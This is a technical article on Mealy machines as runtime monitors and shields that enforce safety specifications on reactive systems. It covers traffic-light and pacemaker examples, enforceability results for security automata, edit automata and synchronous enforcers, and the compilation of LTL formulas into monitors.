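# Mealy machines as runtime monitors and action filters for enforcing safety specifications

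## What is a Mealy machine, and how does one filter a system's outputs?

A Mealy machine is a finite-state machine that reads one input symbol at each step and produces one output symbol, which depends on its current state and that input. Engineers have used Mealy machines since the 1950s to describe switching circuits with memory. They are also convenient for enforcing a safety rule on a complicated system while it runs, a practice computer scientists call runtime enforcement. A small Mealy machine sits between a controller and whatever the controller acts on, keeps track of what has happened so far, and replaces any controller output that would break the rule.

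Filtering a controller's outputs is useful because the controller may be too complicated to check. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) considered hardware designs that are too large for model checking (an automated, exhaustive search for violations of a property) and third-party components that come without source code. They proposed leaving the design alone and attaching a small circuit, called a shield, that enforces a few critical properties, so that only the shield has to be certified. The term is now used well beyond hardware. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) use it for runtime mechanisms that restrict a controller's actions to guarantee safety. In one of their examples, a vehicle near an obstacle has to avoid a collision while respecting limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.

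### The machine

Formally, a Mealy machine is a tuple (Q, q₀, I, O, δ, λ), where Q is a finite set of states, q₀ is the initial state, and I and O are finite sets of symbols called the input and output alphabets. Given a state and an input symbol, the transition function δ returns the next state and the output function λ returns an output symbol. Both functions are defined for every state and input symbol, so the machine can always process the next input. Given the inputs x₀, x₁, x₂, …, it emits λ(q₀, x₀), λ(q₁, x₁), λ(q₂, x₂), …, where qₙ₊₁ = δ(qₙ, xₙ). A symbol often represents several on/off signals at once, so three signals make an alphabet of eight symbols.

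Mealy machines are named after George H. Mealy. His *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955) drew on work by D. A. Huffman and E. F. Moore and gave circuit designers a formal procedure to replace the more intuitive ones they were used to. Moore's version differs only in that its output function takes just the state. Each step's output is therefore fixed before that step's input arrives, and the input can affect only later outputs.

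This difference affects which specifications a machine can meet. Ehlers (2011), in *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis*, gives a minimal example in which an output signal g must be on at every step exactly when an input signal r is on. A Mealy machine with a single state does this by copying r to g. No Moore machine can do it, because it would have to set g before receiving r. If g only has to match r from the previous step, a Moore machine with two states is enough. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023) notes that any specification a Moore machine can meet, a Mealy machine can meet too, but not vice versa.

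*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difference in terms of histories. It defines a controller as any function ρ from finite input histories to outputs. Under Mealy semantics, the output at step i is ρ applied to the inputs up to and including step i. Under Moore semantics, the history stops at step i − 1. This definition does not limit ρ to finite memory. But if any such function satisfies a requirement in linear temporal logic, the usual formal language for specifications of this kind, then some finite machine does too (Ehlers treats this as well known), so it is enough to consider finite machines.

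A filter needs to be a Mealy machine rather than a Moore machine because its input at each step includes the output that the controller has just proposed. A Mealy filter reads the proposal and corrects it within the same step. A Moore filter would have to emit its own output before reading the proposal, so it could not even pass a harmless output through unchanged unless it guessed correctly or delayed every output by a step. A Mealy filter does have to complete its computation in the short time between the controller producing an output and the equipment acting on it.

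### Traces and safety properties

The controller, with or without a filter, is a reactive system, meaning that it produces an output for each input and never terminates. The trace of a run is the infinite sequence (x₀, y₀)(x₁, y₁)(x₂, y₂)…, where each pair contains the input and output of one step. A property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce is in the set, whatever the inputs are.

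Most of the properties of interest here are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) calls P a safety property if, for every infinite execution outside P, there is some number i such that no continuation of the first i steps lies in P. So the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The paper's examples include mutual exclusion (two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time) and first-come-first-served. Liveness properties, such as "every request eventually gets service", don't meet this definition, because the good thing could still happen after any finite stretch of behaviour.

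Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a bad prefix as a finite word x such that x followed by y violates the property for every infinite word y. Any extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so it is enough to look for a minimal bad prefix, one with no shorter bad prefix inside it. Their example is the property that contains only the infinite words 000… and 111…. Every other infinite word over 0 and 1 switches symbols at some point, and no continuation can undo the switch, so the minimal bad prefix ends at the first switch.

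A safety automaton detects bad prefixes with finite memory. It is a tuple (Q, q₀, Σ, δ, F), where Σ is the set of input-output pairs, δ gives the next state for each state and pair, and F is the set of safe states. The automaton reads the trace pair by pair, and the trace satisfies the property if the automaton never leaves F. It usually needs only one unsafe state with no way out, which Duret-Lutz and colleagues call a rejecting sink. The example with 000… and 111… needs four states: nothing read so far, only zeros so far, only ones so far, and the sink.

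A state may belong to F even though every path from it ends in the sink. If the designer removes such states from F, the automaton leaves F exactly on the last symbol of the minimal bad prefix. To combine properties, one runs their automata in parallel and counts the joint state as safe when every component is safe. The result is again a safety automaton.

### Monitors, filters and the wiring between them

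A monitor is a Mealy machine that runs a safety automaton and reports the result. Its input alphabet consists of the system's input-output pairs, and its output alphabet consists of verdicts such as "no violation yet" and "violated". It does not change the system's outputs, so by the time it reports a violation, the system has already emitted the offending output. A filter reads the same pairs, but it has the same output alphabet as the system, and its outputs go to the environment in place of the system's.

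The literature is looser with these words. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, describes runtime enforcement as a technique in which a monitor modifies the execution of a system, and other authors speak of an enforcer. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), which treats the controlled system as a black box, sets out what an enforcer owes its users:

- Whatever it has released up to any moment must satisfy the property.
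- It cannot take anything back, so its output for a longer input must continue its output for a shorter one.
- If the next event would keep the released trace within the property, it must forward that event without modification.

A Mealy filter meets the no-retraction condition automatically, because it emits one symbol per step and never returns to it. Whether it meets the other two depends on how its designer fills in δ and λ. (The 2026 enforcers may also delay, suppress or insert events. Bloem and colleagues allow their shield none of this, nor may it halt the system.)

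The system and the filter form a serial composition, as Bloem and colleagues define it. Let the system be D = (Q, q₀, I, O, δ, λ) and the filter be S = (Q′, q₀′, I × O, O, δ′, λ′). A single step goes as follows.

1. The environment supplies an input x.
2. D, in state q, proposes the output y = λ(q, x) and moves to δ(q, x).
3. S, in state q′, reads the pair (x, y), emits the output y′ = λ′(q′, (x, y)) and moves to δ′(q′, (x, y)).
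4. The world receives y′.

The combination, D ∘ S, is also a Mealy machine from I to O. Its states are the pairs (q, q′), and its trace consists of the pairs (x, y′). The safety property must hold for that trace, even if D's own proposals violate it.

D's next state depends on x, not on y′, so D moves to the same state whether or not S corrects its output. A correction can affect D's behaviour only through later inputs. S can change only outputs, so it has to find one that is acceptable with whatever input the environment supplies.

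S contains no information about the inner workings of D, which accounts for most of its practical appeal. Bloem and colleagues call a shield generic if it works for every design that satisfies any properties the shield's builder assumes. Their definition of a good generic shield covers all sequences of inputs and proposed outputs, so the guarantee holds even if D is large or infinite. Building S requires only the property, whereas analysing D ∘ S directly would require multiplying the states of the two machines. The same S also still works after D is redesigned, which Bloem and colleagues count as an advantage for certification.

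### A traffic light with a filter

Bloem and colleagues explain their method with a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The controller has one input p, which is 1 when an emergency vehicle is approaching and 0 otherwise. It has two outputs, h for the highway light and f for the farm-road light, each red or green. The interface is tiny, but the controller behind it might coordinate with other crossings, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and adjust itself to the time of day and the weather. Nobody may be able to verify all that. The safety rules are short:

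- The two lights are never both green.
- When p = 1, both lights are red.
- Green never passes directly from one road to the other. Both lights have to be red in between.

Leave out the ban on direct switches for the moment. The other rules concern a single step at a time, so a truth table over p, h and f settles everything. Of its eight rows, four are violations: both lights green with p = 0, and any green light at all with p = 1. A filter could satisfy the rules by showing red on both roads for ever, but then there would be little point in having a controller. It should change the output in the four bad rows and nowhere else. For p = 1 the only legal replacement is red on both roads. For both lights green with p = 0 there are three candidates, and Bloem and colleagues pick green for the highway and red for the farm road. With 1 for green and 0 for red, the corrected outputs h′ and f′ are

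h′ = ¬p ∧ h

f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f

The highway gets a green light if the controller requests it and there is no emergency. The farm road gets a green light if the controller requests it, there is no emergency, and the controller has not also requested green for the highway. This filter is a Mealy machine with one state, so it has no memory.

The ban on direct switches rules out such a simple filter. When p = 0, a green light for the farm road alone is allowed if both lights were red in the previous step but not if the highway was green, and p, h and f have the same values in both cases. The filter therefore has to remember the previous lights, which takes three states. The state is H if the highway was green, F if the farm road was green, and B if both lights were red. The automaton starts in H and moves to an additional error state whenever a rule is violated.

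| Current state | Both red (p = 0 or 1) | Only highway green, p = 0 | Only farm road green, p = 0 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | go to B | stay in H | error | error |
| B | stay in B | go to H | go to F | error |
| F | go to B | error | stay in F | error |

"Anything else" covers both lights being green, and any green light while p = 1. The ban on direct switches means only that every route from H to F passes through B.

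The table as it stands is a safety automaton, and a monitor could run it. To turn it into a filter, the designer keeps the legal entries, where the filter copies the proposal, and gives each error entry a legal output to emit instead and the matching next state. When p = 1, the replacement is always red on both roads, and the next state is B. When p = 0, the designer has a choice. In F, if the controller proposes green for both roads, the filter can show green for the farm road alone and stay in F, or show red for both and go to B. A sensible policy is to change as few lights as possible, which here means turning only the highway light red. The choice also determines the state from which the filter checks the next proposal, so a poor choice can cause unnecessary corrections later.

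In a five-step run with that policy, an emergency vehicle is approaching only in step four. The controller proposes green for the highway in step one, for the farm road in steps two through four, and for both in step five.

- In step one the filter, in H, passes the highway's green light.
- In step two it reads a direct switch, shows red on both roads instead, and moves to B.
- In step three the same proposal is legal, so the farm road gets its green light one step late and the filter is in F.
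- In step four p = 1, so both lights go red and the filter returns to B.
- In step five it reads green for both roads. Turning either light red would do. If the designer has favoured the highway, as in the memoryless filter, the highway gets green and the filter is back in H.

The memoryless filter would have let the direct switch through in step two. A monitor that read the controller's raw proposals would have reported a violation at that step and every later one, because the first two steps form a minimal bad prefix.

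For this specification, Bloem and colleagues' tool produced a shield in a fraction of a second. The circuit had 6 latches (one-bit memory cells) and 95 multiplexers, which a standard optimiser reduced to 5 latches and 41 gates. This is still larger than necessary, because most of the circuit's states are unreachable or duplicate one another. Removing these leaves a machine with three states, which match H, B and F. The group then attached the shield to a traffic-light controller in which they had planted bugs.

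The crossing is easy to filter because red on both roads is legal in every state and for either value of p. The filter always has a legal output, so it can decide each step separately. If another rule forbade keeping both lights red for two steps in a row, no filter would have a legal output throughout an emergency that lasted two steps.

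## Which specifications can a filter enforce without stopping or delaying the system?

Much of the theory of runtime enforcement assumes that the enforcement mechanism may prevent a forbidden action by halting the program, dropping some of its actions or delaying them. A filter on a reactive system can do none of this. At a road crossing, for example, a filter with no legal output left is stuck. Such filters can therefore enforce fewer specifications, and how many fewer depends on whether they may change the system's inputs as well as its outputs.

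### Halting, editing and holding back

Suppose a program reads a file, sends a message, and then writes an audit record. This sequence violates a policy that forbids sending after reading, but it satisfies a policy under which any program that takes an action must eventually write an audit record.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and terminate the program if its next step would violate the policy. It models them as security automata, which resemble safety automata but may have infinitely many states. The automaton receives each step as a symbol before the program takes it. If the automaton has a transition for that symbol from its current state, the program takes the step. Otherwise, the mechanism terminates the program. Schneider's own example, the ban on sending after reading, needs one state for "no file read yet" and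 another for "file read", which has no transition for a send. The mechanism therefore allows the read and terminates the program before the send.

Schneider showed that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. A mechanism must reject a bad sequence and all its continuations, even if some continuation would make it acceptable, because the program might stop before reaching that point. It must also reject every bad execution after finitely many steps. Together, these two requirements define a safety property. The mechanism also observes only one execution at a time. It therefore can't enforce restrictions on information flow, because whether one variable reveals another depends on the values both would take in other executions.

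The audit policy is not a safety property, because the full sequence satisfies it even though the read alone and the read followed by the send both violate it. A security automaton would have to either halt the program at the read, which cuts short a legal run, or allow the read and risk the program stopping without an audit.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) made Schneider's result exact and then looked at stronger mechanisms. It required soundness, meaning that the observable output obeys the policy, and transparency, meaning that a run that already obeys the policy keeps its meaning. The main results use a strict version of transparency, in which such a run comes through unchanged. A mechanism that can only accept or halt meets both requirements for exactly those safety properties that permit the empty sequence and for which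 a computer can decide whether a finite sequence is legal.

Their edit automata can also suppress an action or insert one. For the audit policy, an edit automaton suppresses the read and the send while the program continues as if both had happened. When the program attempts the audit, the automaton emits all three actions in order. If the program never attempts the audit, the automaton emits nothing, and the empty sequence is legal.

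This trick works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, in which an infinite sequence is legal exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are legal. The automaton releases everything it has held whenever the sequence so far is legal. This happens infinitely often in a legal infinite sequence, so the automaton eventually releases every action. If the infinite sequence is illegal, the releases stop at some point, and the output is the longest legal beginning. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, including the audit policy.

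"The program eventually closes every resource it opens" is a liveness property but not a renewal property. A program might open resource 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3, and so on. The infinite sequence is legal, but at least one resource is open after every step, so an edit automaton could never release the actions it withholds. Under the strict version of transparency, edit automata can enforce only renewal properties, apart from a corner case in which only one legal continuation remains.

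A buffering enforcer holds actions until the sequence is known to be legal and then releases them. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, describe edit automata the same way, where suppressing an action freezes it and inserting it later releases it. The construction for renewal properties only needs to freeze and release actions, so a buffer can enforce all of them. However, a pure buffer can't drop one action and carry on with the next, or add an action that the program never attempted. The mechanisms behave as follows on the example sequence.

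| Mechanism | No send after a read | Any activity must lead to an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Security automaton | emits the read, then halts the program | cannot enforce it |
| Edit automaton | can emit the read, drop the send and emit the audit | emits nothing until the audit, then all three |
| Buffering enforcer | emits the read and holds the rest for ever | emits nothing until the audit, then all three |

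Holding actions back works only if nothing outside the mechanism depends on them in the meantime. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't report an email as sent, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide whether to send the email.

### Why a reactive system allows none of this

A filter for a reactive system has to produce an output within the same step, as Bloem and colleagues require of their shields. Suppose a filter at a crossing holds back a green light. The lights still have to show something, and drivers will act on it. By the time the filter could release the green light, the input that prompted it is out of date. Halting the system doesn't help either, because a dark traffic light is unsafe.

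The general theory calls part of this requirement precise enforcement. Falcone's slides, *On the Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties*, contrast it with a delayed version. After i steps of a legal run, a precise mechanism has output exactly those i steps, while a delayed one may have output only a shorter beginning of the run, so it can use a buffer. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) consider precise enforcement often the right standard for interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program can continue. Reactive systems are always in this position. Their filters must also produce output at every step of an illegal run, where precise enforcement doesn't specify when output is due.

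A filter cannot enforce a liveness property if it must leave an output unchanged whenever the trace so far could still satisfy the property. By definition, every finite trace could still satisfy a liveness property, so the filter never has grounds to intervene, even if the controller postpones the required event forever. One could relax the rule and let the filter produce the event itself, say whenever a hundred steps have passed without it. But such a filter enforces a deadline of a hundred steps, which is a stronger property than "eventually".

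Writing the deadline into the specification is better. "Every request eventually receives a grant" becomes "every request receives a grant within N steps", which a trace violates as soon as a request has waited too long. The bounded version is a safety property, and its automaton has to count how long requests have waited. If one grant answers all pending requests, the automaton only needs to track the oldest. That takes N + 1 safe states, one for no pending request and one for each waiting time from 1 to N. The filter passes the controller's outputs through until the count reaches N. If the controller still doesn't propose a grant at that step, the filter adds one.

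The counter for a single client is small. A deadline of 1,000 steps needs 1,001 states, which fit into ten bits. Clients that need separate grants need separate counters, and three counters with this deadline have about a billion joint states. A circuit can still store the counts in thirty bits, but an algorithm that lists the joint states one by one needs a lot of computation. If only one client can receive a grant at a time and two deadlines expire on the same step, the filter has to issue one of the grants early. Determining how early requires solving a safety game.

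A deadline may not be a pure safety property if the program can stop. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires a program to release each resource within ten steps of acquiring it. A program that stops after eight steps without releasing the resource has broken the policy, although it could have complied by continuing. This problem does not arise for a reactive system, because it never stops.

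Whether a deadline can be enforced also depends on the unit of time. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than some fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property, but his mechanisms can't enforce it, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit is a number of program steps, they can enforce it by halting the program, although nobody then gets the resource. A filter on a reactive system can't stop the steps, so it has to meet the deadline by producing the required event, such as issuing a grant or switching on a green light. It can't make a robot reach a door within 1,000 steps, because the robot's position is an input. Basin (2012) adds this difference to the theory by distinguishing actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

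A Mealy filter also has finite memory, so it cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example of one that needs more requires a variable to equal, at each step, the sum of all its earlier values. He doubts that policies of practical interest need much storage, and the rules in the examples here don't.

So the candidates for a filter are the safety properties that a finite automaton can recognise. A filter still cannot enforce some of these, such as the crossing's rules combined with a ban on keeping both lights red for two steps in a row. Schneider had already remarked that the set of enforceable policies would shrink if a mechanism always had to let the program continue with a different step instead of terminating it.

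### Synchronous enforcers

*Runtime Enforcement of Reactive Systems using Synchronous Enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) identifies exactly which specifications a filter can enforce without stopping or delaying the system when it can edit inputs as well as outputs. The paper covers synchronous programs, which at each step read all their inputs, compute once and emit all their outputs. The enforcer treats the program as a black box, and can change an input before the program reads it and an output before the environment receives it.

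The property φ comes as a safety automaton over input-output pairs, with a single violating sink q_v. An enforcer for φ is a function E from finite traces to finite traces that meets five requirements for every trace σ and pair (x, y):

- Soundness: E(σ) satisfies φ.
- Monotonicity: if σ is a beginning of σ′, then E(σ) is a beginning of E(σ′), which is the no-retraction condition again.
- Instantaneity: E(σ) has the same length as σ, which rules out delaying, inserting and suppressing.
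- Transparency: if E(σ) followed by (x, y) satisfies φ, then E(σ·(x, y)) = E(σ)·(x, y).
- Causality: E(σ·(x, y)) = E(σ)·(x′, y′), where the enforcer fixes x′ before the program runs and y′ afterwards. It takes x′ from the inputs that φ still permits and y′ from the outputs that are safe together with x′.

Transparency is stricter for Pinisetty and colleagues than in the work on edit automata. Ligatti and colleagues protect only runs that are legal from beginning to end, so a mechanism that has made one correction may edit the rest of the run freely. Pinisetty and colleagues require the enforcer to pass on each new pair that legally continues what it has already released, however many corrections it has made before.

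The running example has two inputs, A and B, and one output, R. B must never occur together with A or R. At each step, with the automaton in state q, the enforcer proceeds as follows.

1. It reads the input x from the environment.
2. If some output y would make (x, y) safe in q, it sets x′ = x. Otherwise it picks an x′ for which a safe output exists.
3. It runs the program on x′ and reads the program's output y.
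4. If (x′, y) is safe in q, it sets y′ = y. Otherwise it picks a y′ that is safe with x′.
5. It releases (x′, y′) and moves the automaton to the corresponding next state.

Suppose the environment supplies A and B together. No value of R makes this legal, so the enforcer has to change the input, for instance to A alone. The program then computes its output from A and may emit R. If B arrives alone at the next step, the enforcer leaves the input unchanged, because B without R is legal. If the program emits R, the enforcer switches R off. Two separate enforcers, one checking only inputs and the other only outputs, couldn't enforce the rule about B and R, because it links an input to an output.

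Steps 2 and 4 may allow more than one replacement. Pinisetty and colleagues make the enforcer deterministic by fixing the choices in advance, with one replacement input for each state and one replacement output for each state and input. The enforcer then needs two table lookups per step. They describe the editing as minimal, but this refers only to when the enforcer edits. The five requirements allow it to pick a replacement that changes every signal when changing one would have been enough.

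### What editing inputs makes possible

Not every safety property has an enforcer of this kind. Consider an automaton that permits any pair in the first step and none in the second. Whatever the enforcer releases in the second step violates the property, and it isn't allowed to release nothing. Pinisetty and colleagues prove that φ is enforceable exactly when its automaton, after removal of unreachable states, meets this condition:

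for every state q ≠ q_v, there are an input x and an output y with δ(q, (x, y)) ≠ q_v.

If the condition holds, the enforcer never gets stuck, because it keeps or picks only inputs for which a safe output exists. The condition is also necessary. Suppose it fails, so that every input-output pair leads from some state q to q_v. Some legal trace leads to q, and to be transparent the enforcer must pass that trace through unchanged. Anything it releases at the next step then violates the specification.

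The corresponding condition for a filter that can edit only outputs is stronger:

for every state q ≠ q_v and every input x, there is an output y with δ(q, (x, y)) ≠ q_v.

An output-only filter needs a safe output for every input the environment can send, whereas a synchronous enforcer can also replace the input, so it needs only one safe input-output pair in each state. In the example with A, B and R, the automaton has one safe state. In that state, the input "A and B" has no safe output but the other three inputs do, so a synchronous enforcer exists and an output-only filter does not.

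It may be possible to repair an automaton that fails the weaker condition. Pinisetty and colleagues delete any state from which every pair leads to q_v, redirect its incoming transitions to q_v, and repeat. In one of their examples, the first pair may be (0, 0), after which every continuation is allowed, or (1, 1), after which every continuation is a violation. The repair removes (1, 1), so the property then requires every trace to start with (0, 0). This excludes no acceptable infinite trace, because none that started with (1, 1) satisfied the original property. The same reasoning applies in general, so after the repair a synchronous enforcer exists for every finite-state safety property that at least one infinite trace satisfies. In the example, however, a first input of 1 no longer has any safe output, so the enforcer has to change that input to 0.

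The guarantee, however, applies to the edited trace, which contains the x′ that the program read rather than the x that actually happened. At the crossing with the ban on staying red, no output-only filter can handle a two-step emergency. A synchronous enforcer can. In the second step it changes p to 0, so the controller reads that there is no emergency, and it ensures that exactly one road gets a green light. The released trace satisfies every rule, but the ambulance is still approaching. Editing inputs is therefore sensible when the input is likely to be wrong, as with a faulty sensor, but dangerous when the input is accurate.

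Pinisetty and colleagues tested their method on a pacemaker in a closed-loop simulation, with a heart model designed to produce flawed pulses. The enforcer edits inputs so that atrial and ventricular signals never reach the pacemaker simultaneously, and edits outputs so that the pacemaker never paces both chambers simultaneously. The input edit removes an error if a sensor misread the heart, but if the heart did produce both signals, it hides a real event from the pacemaker.

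The group generated the enforcers automatically from safety automata and measured the time per step on an embedded board with a 1 GHz ARM processor. They ran each program five times for 1,000 steps, with and without its enforcer. These are some of the mean times:

| Program | Lines of code | Properties enforced | Without enforcer (µs) | With enforcer (µs) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and one output | 28 | 1 | 0.998 | 1.368 | 37% |
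| Faulty heart | 43 | 2 | 1.346 | 1.869 | 39% |
| Traffic light | 171 | 3 | 4.039 | 4.707 | 17% |
| Pacemaker | 271 | 2 | 7.302 | 8.318 | 14% |
| Pacemaker with faulty heart | 314 | 2 | 9.195 | 10.306 | 12% |

The percentage overhead falls as the programs grow. Pinisetty and colleagues attribute this to the constant time needed to call the program through the enforcer, which they measured at 0.1 µs using an empty program and no properties. That can't be the whole explanation, because the absolute overhead rises from about 0.4 µs for the smallest program in the table to 1.1 µs for the largest. The percentage falls because the programs' own running time grows even faster. An extra microsecond per step is negligible for a pacemaker, but these are average times, and a device with hard deadlines needs a bound on the worst case.

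## How is a temporal-logic formula compiled into a finite-state machine?

The safety automaton for the road crossing has few enough states for a designer to write it by hand. For longer specifications, designers usually write a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) and have a program translate it. The program can start from a formula about the past, rewrite the formula as the trace unfolds, or build a nondeterministic automaton first. These methods differ in how large the machine can get and in whether it detects every violation in time, which matters more for a filter than for a monitor.

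### Linear temporal logic and its safety fragment

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) to computer science in 1977. An LTL formula describes one infinite trace. The formula combines on/off signals using the logical connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and temporal operators that refer to later steps.

| Formula | Name | It holds at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| Xφ | next | φ holds at step i + 1 |
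| Gφ | always | φ holds at step i and every later step |
| Fφ | eventually | φ holds at step i or some later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some step k ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to k − 1 |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds at step i and every later step |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. The temporal operators X and U would be enough, because F and G can be defined from them. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines Fφ as "true U φ" and Gφ as ¬F¬φ.

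Suppose a controller must not take an action p between a request q and its approval r. In LTL, this is

G(q → (¬p W r)).

Whenever there is a request (q), the action (p) must stay off until an approval (r) arrives, or forever if none does. An approval in the same step as the request lifts the ban, but an earlier one doesn't count. When no request is pending, the controller may take the action freely. With U in place of W, the formula would also require every request to be approved eventually. That is a liveness requirement, and the filter couldn't produce the approval itself because r is an input.

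The syntax of the version with W is enough to show that it is a safety property. Kupferman and Vardi cite a result by Sistla that a formula is a safety property if, once all negations are pushed inwards until they apply only to signals, its only temporal operators are G and X. W can also be allowed, because φ W ψ fails only if φ fails at some step and ψ has failed at every step up to and including that one. If each of these failures can be detected after finitely many steps, so can the failure of the whole formula. With its negations pushed inwards, the example becomes G(¬q ∨ (¬p W r)), which uses only G and W.

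This test is sufficient but not necessary. G(s ∨ F false) contains F, but it only requires the signal s to be always on, because F false can never hold. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete, so the known algorithms may take exponential time. Every safety property that LTL can express can be written in the normal form Gφ, where φ refers only to the present and the past, a result Kupferman and Vardi take from Manna and Pnueli.

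### Past-time formulas

A machine can evaluate a formula about the past because it has already seen the steps the formula refers to. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) gives an algorithm for doing this. Its logic has operators such as "previously", "always in the past" and "since", as well as an interval operator [φ, ψ), which holds if φ held at some step and ψ has not held from that step up to now.

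The algorithm relies on the fact that each of these operators can be computed by looking back a single step. For the interval operator, the rule is:

[φ, ψ) holds now if ψ does not hold now, and either φ holds now or [φ, ψ) held at the previous step.

The compiler numbers the subformulas so that each has a smaller number than its parts. At each step, the generated program computes their truth values from the highest number down, using the new observation and the values from the previous step. It reports a violation if the whole formula is false, then overwrites the old values with the new ones. The work per step is proportional to the length of the formula, and the program does not need to store the trace.

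In its simplest form, the program keeps two bits per subformula, one for the current step and one for the previous step. Havelund and Roşu give an example with nine subformulas, which takes 18 bits. But the program needs an old value only where a temporal operator refers to the previous step, so one stored bit per temporal operator is enough. The example has three such operators, so it needs only three bits. Havelund and Roşu suggest that the same idea could be implemented in hardware to enforce safety requirements on physical devices.

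The request rule is easy to restate in terms of the past: at every step, p and [q, r) must not both hold. It has one operator that looks back, so the machine needs one bit b, which stores the previous value of [q, r) and starts at 0. Let c be the current value. The rule for the interval operator gives

c = (q ∨ b) ∧ ¬r.

A monitor would report a violation whenever p and c are both on. A filter switches p off instead:

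p′ = p ∧ ¬c

next b = c.

This is a complete Mealy machine with two states, b = 0 and b = 1. Its input is the triple (q, r, p), where p is the controller's proposal, and its output is p′. In the following run, the controller proposes the action at every step.

| Step | Request q | Approval r | Proposed p | Stored b | Block c | Emitted p′ | Next b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
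| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Steps 1 and 3 have the same input but different outputs, so a filter without memory could not enforce this rule. In step 2 the filter reacts to the request within the same step, which only a Mealy machine can do. Step 5 shows that the approval still holds after the action in step 4. In step 6 the request and its approval arrive together, so nothing is blocked.

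The run also shows that, under this formula, a single approval clears every pending request. If each request needed its own approval, the filter would have to count outstanding requests, and a finite machine can count only up to a fixed limit. If an approval were meant to cover only one action, the formula would have to include that restriction.

Choosing a replacement is as easy here as at the crossing, because switching p off is always legal. For other specifications, the choice requires solving a safety game.

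### Rewriting the formula after each step

Designers often find it more natural to write formulas about the future. A machine can handle these by rewriting the formula after each step into a new formula that the rest of the trace has to satisfy. This is called progression, and some authors call the result a derivative. Write φ* for the rewritten form of φ. The rules are:

- A signal becomes "true" if it is on in the current step and "false" if it is off.
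- For ¬, ∧, ∨ and →, rewrite the parts.
- Xφ becomes φ.
- Gφ becomes φ* ∧ Gφ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ* ∨ (φ* ∧ (φ U ψ)), and the rule for W has the same form.

*On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) uses progression, which rewrites the formula after each step, to build deterministic automata for a version of LTL on finite traces. The method is correct because a trace satisfies the old formula exactly when the trace without its first step satisfies the new one. *Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness* (2025) points out that formulas with G and W reappear inside their own derivatives. Rewriting can therefore return to a formula it has already produced, which closes a loop in the machine.

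In the example, H stands for ¬p W r (the action is on hold) and R for the whole rule, G(q → H). Rewriting and simplifying R after each possible step gives these results.

| Formula before the step | r on | r off, p on | r off, p off |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, with q off | R | R | R |
| R, with q on | R | false | R ∧ H |
| R ∧ H, with q on or off | R | false | R ∧ H |

Only three formulas occur, and they are the states of the safety automaton. R corresponds to b = 0, R ∧ H corresponds to b = 1, and "false" is the sink. The filter never enters the sink, because it switches p off in the two cases that would lead there. So this method produces the same two-state machine as the past-time formula.

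Without the simplification, the formula could grow forever. If a second request arrives while the first is pending, the rules produce R ∧ H ∧ H, then R ∧ H ∧ H ∧ H after a third, and so on. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* therefore groups formulas that are propositionally equivalent, meaning that they have the same truth table when each temporal subformula is treated as a single variable. Every rewritten formula is a Boolean combination of subformulas of the original. With n subformulas, a truth table has at most 2ⁿ rows, so there are at most 2^(2ⁿ) different tables and the process must stop.

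Propositional equivalence misses some contradictions, however. For example, G(s ∨ XX false) again just says that s is always on. When s goes off, rewriting produces X false ∧ G(s ∨ XX false). This formula is impossible to satisfy, but its truth table doesn't show that, so the machine reaches "false" only one step later. With G(s ∨ F false), the machine never reaches "false", because F false keeps rewriting to itself.

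Kupferman and Vardi classify safety formulas by whether their bad prefixes are informative. Roughly, a bad prefix is informative if it shows the whole violation without the reader having to notice a hidden contradiction. A formula is intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative, accidentally safe if every violating trace has at least one informative prefix, and pathologically safe if some violating trace has none. They expect the last two kinds to be uncommon in practice, since such formulas contain some redundancy. Bauer and colleagues reply that a user who has written one may find it hard to repair by hand, and that Kupferman and Vardi provide a test for such formulas but no algorithm to fix them.

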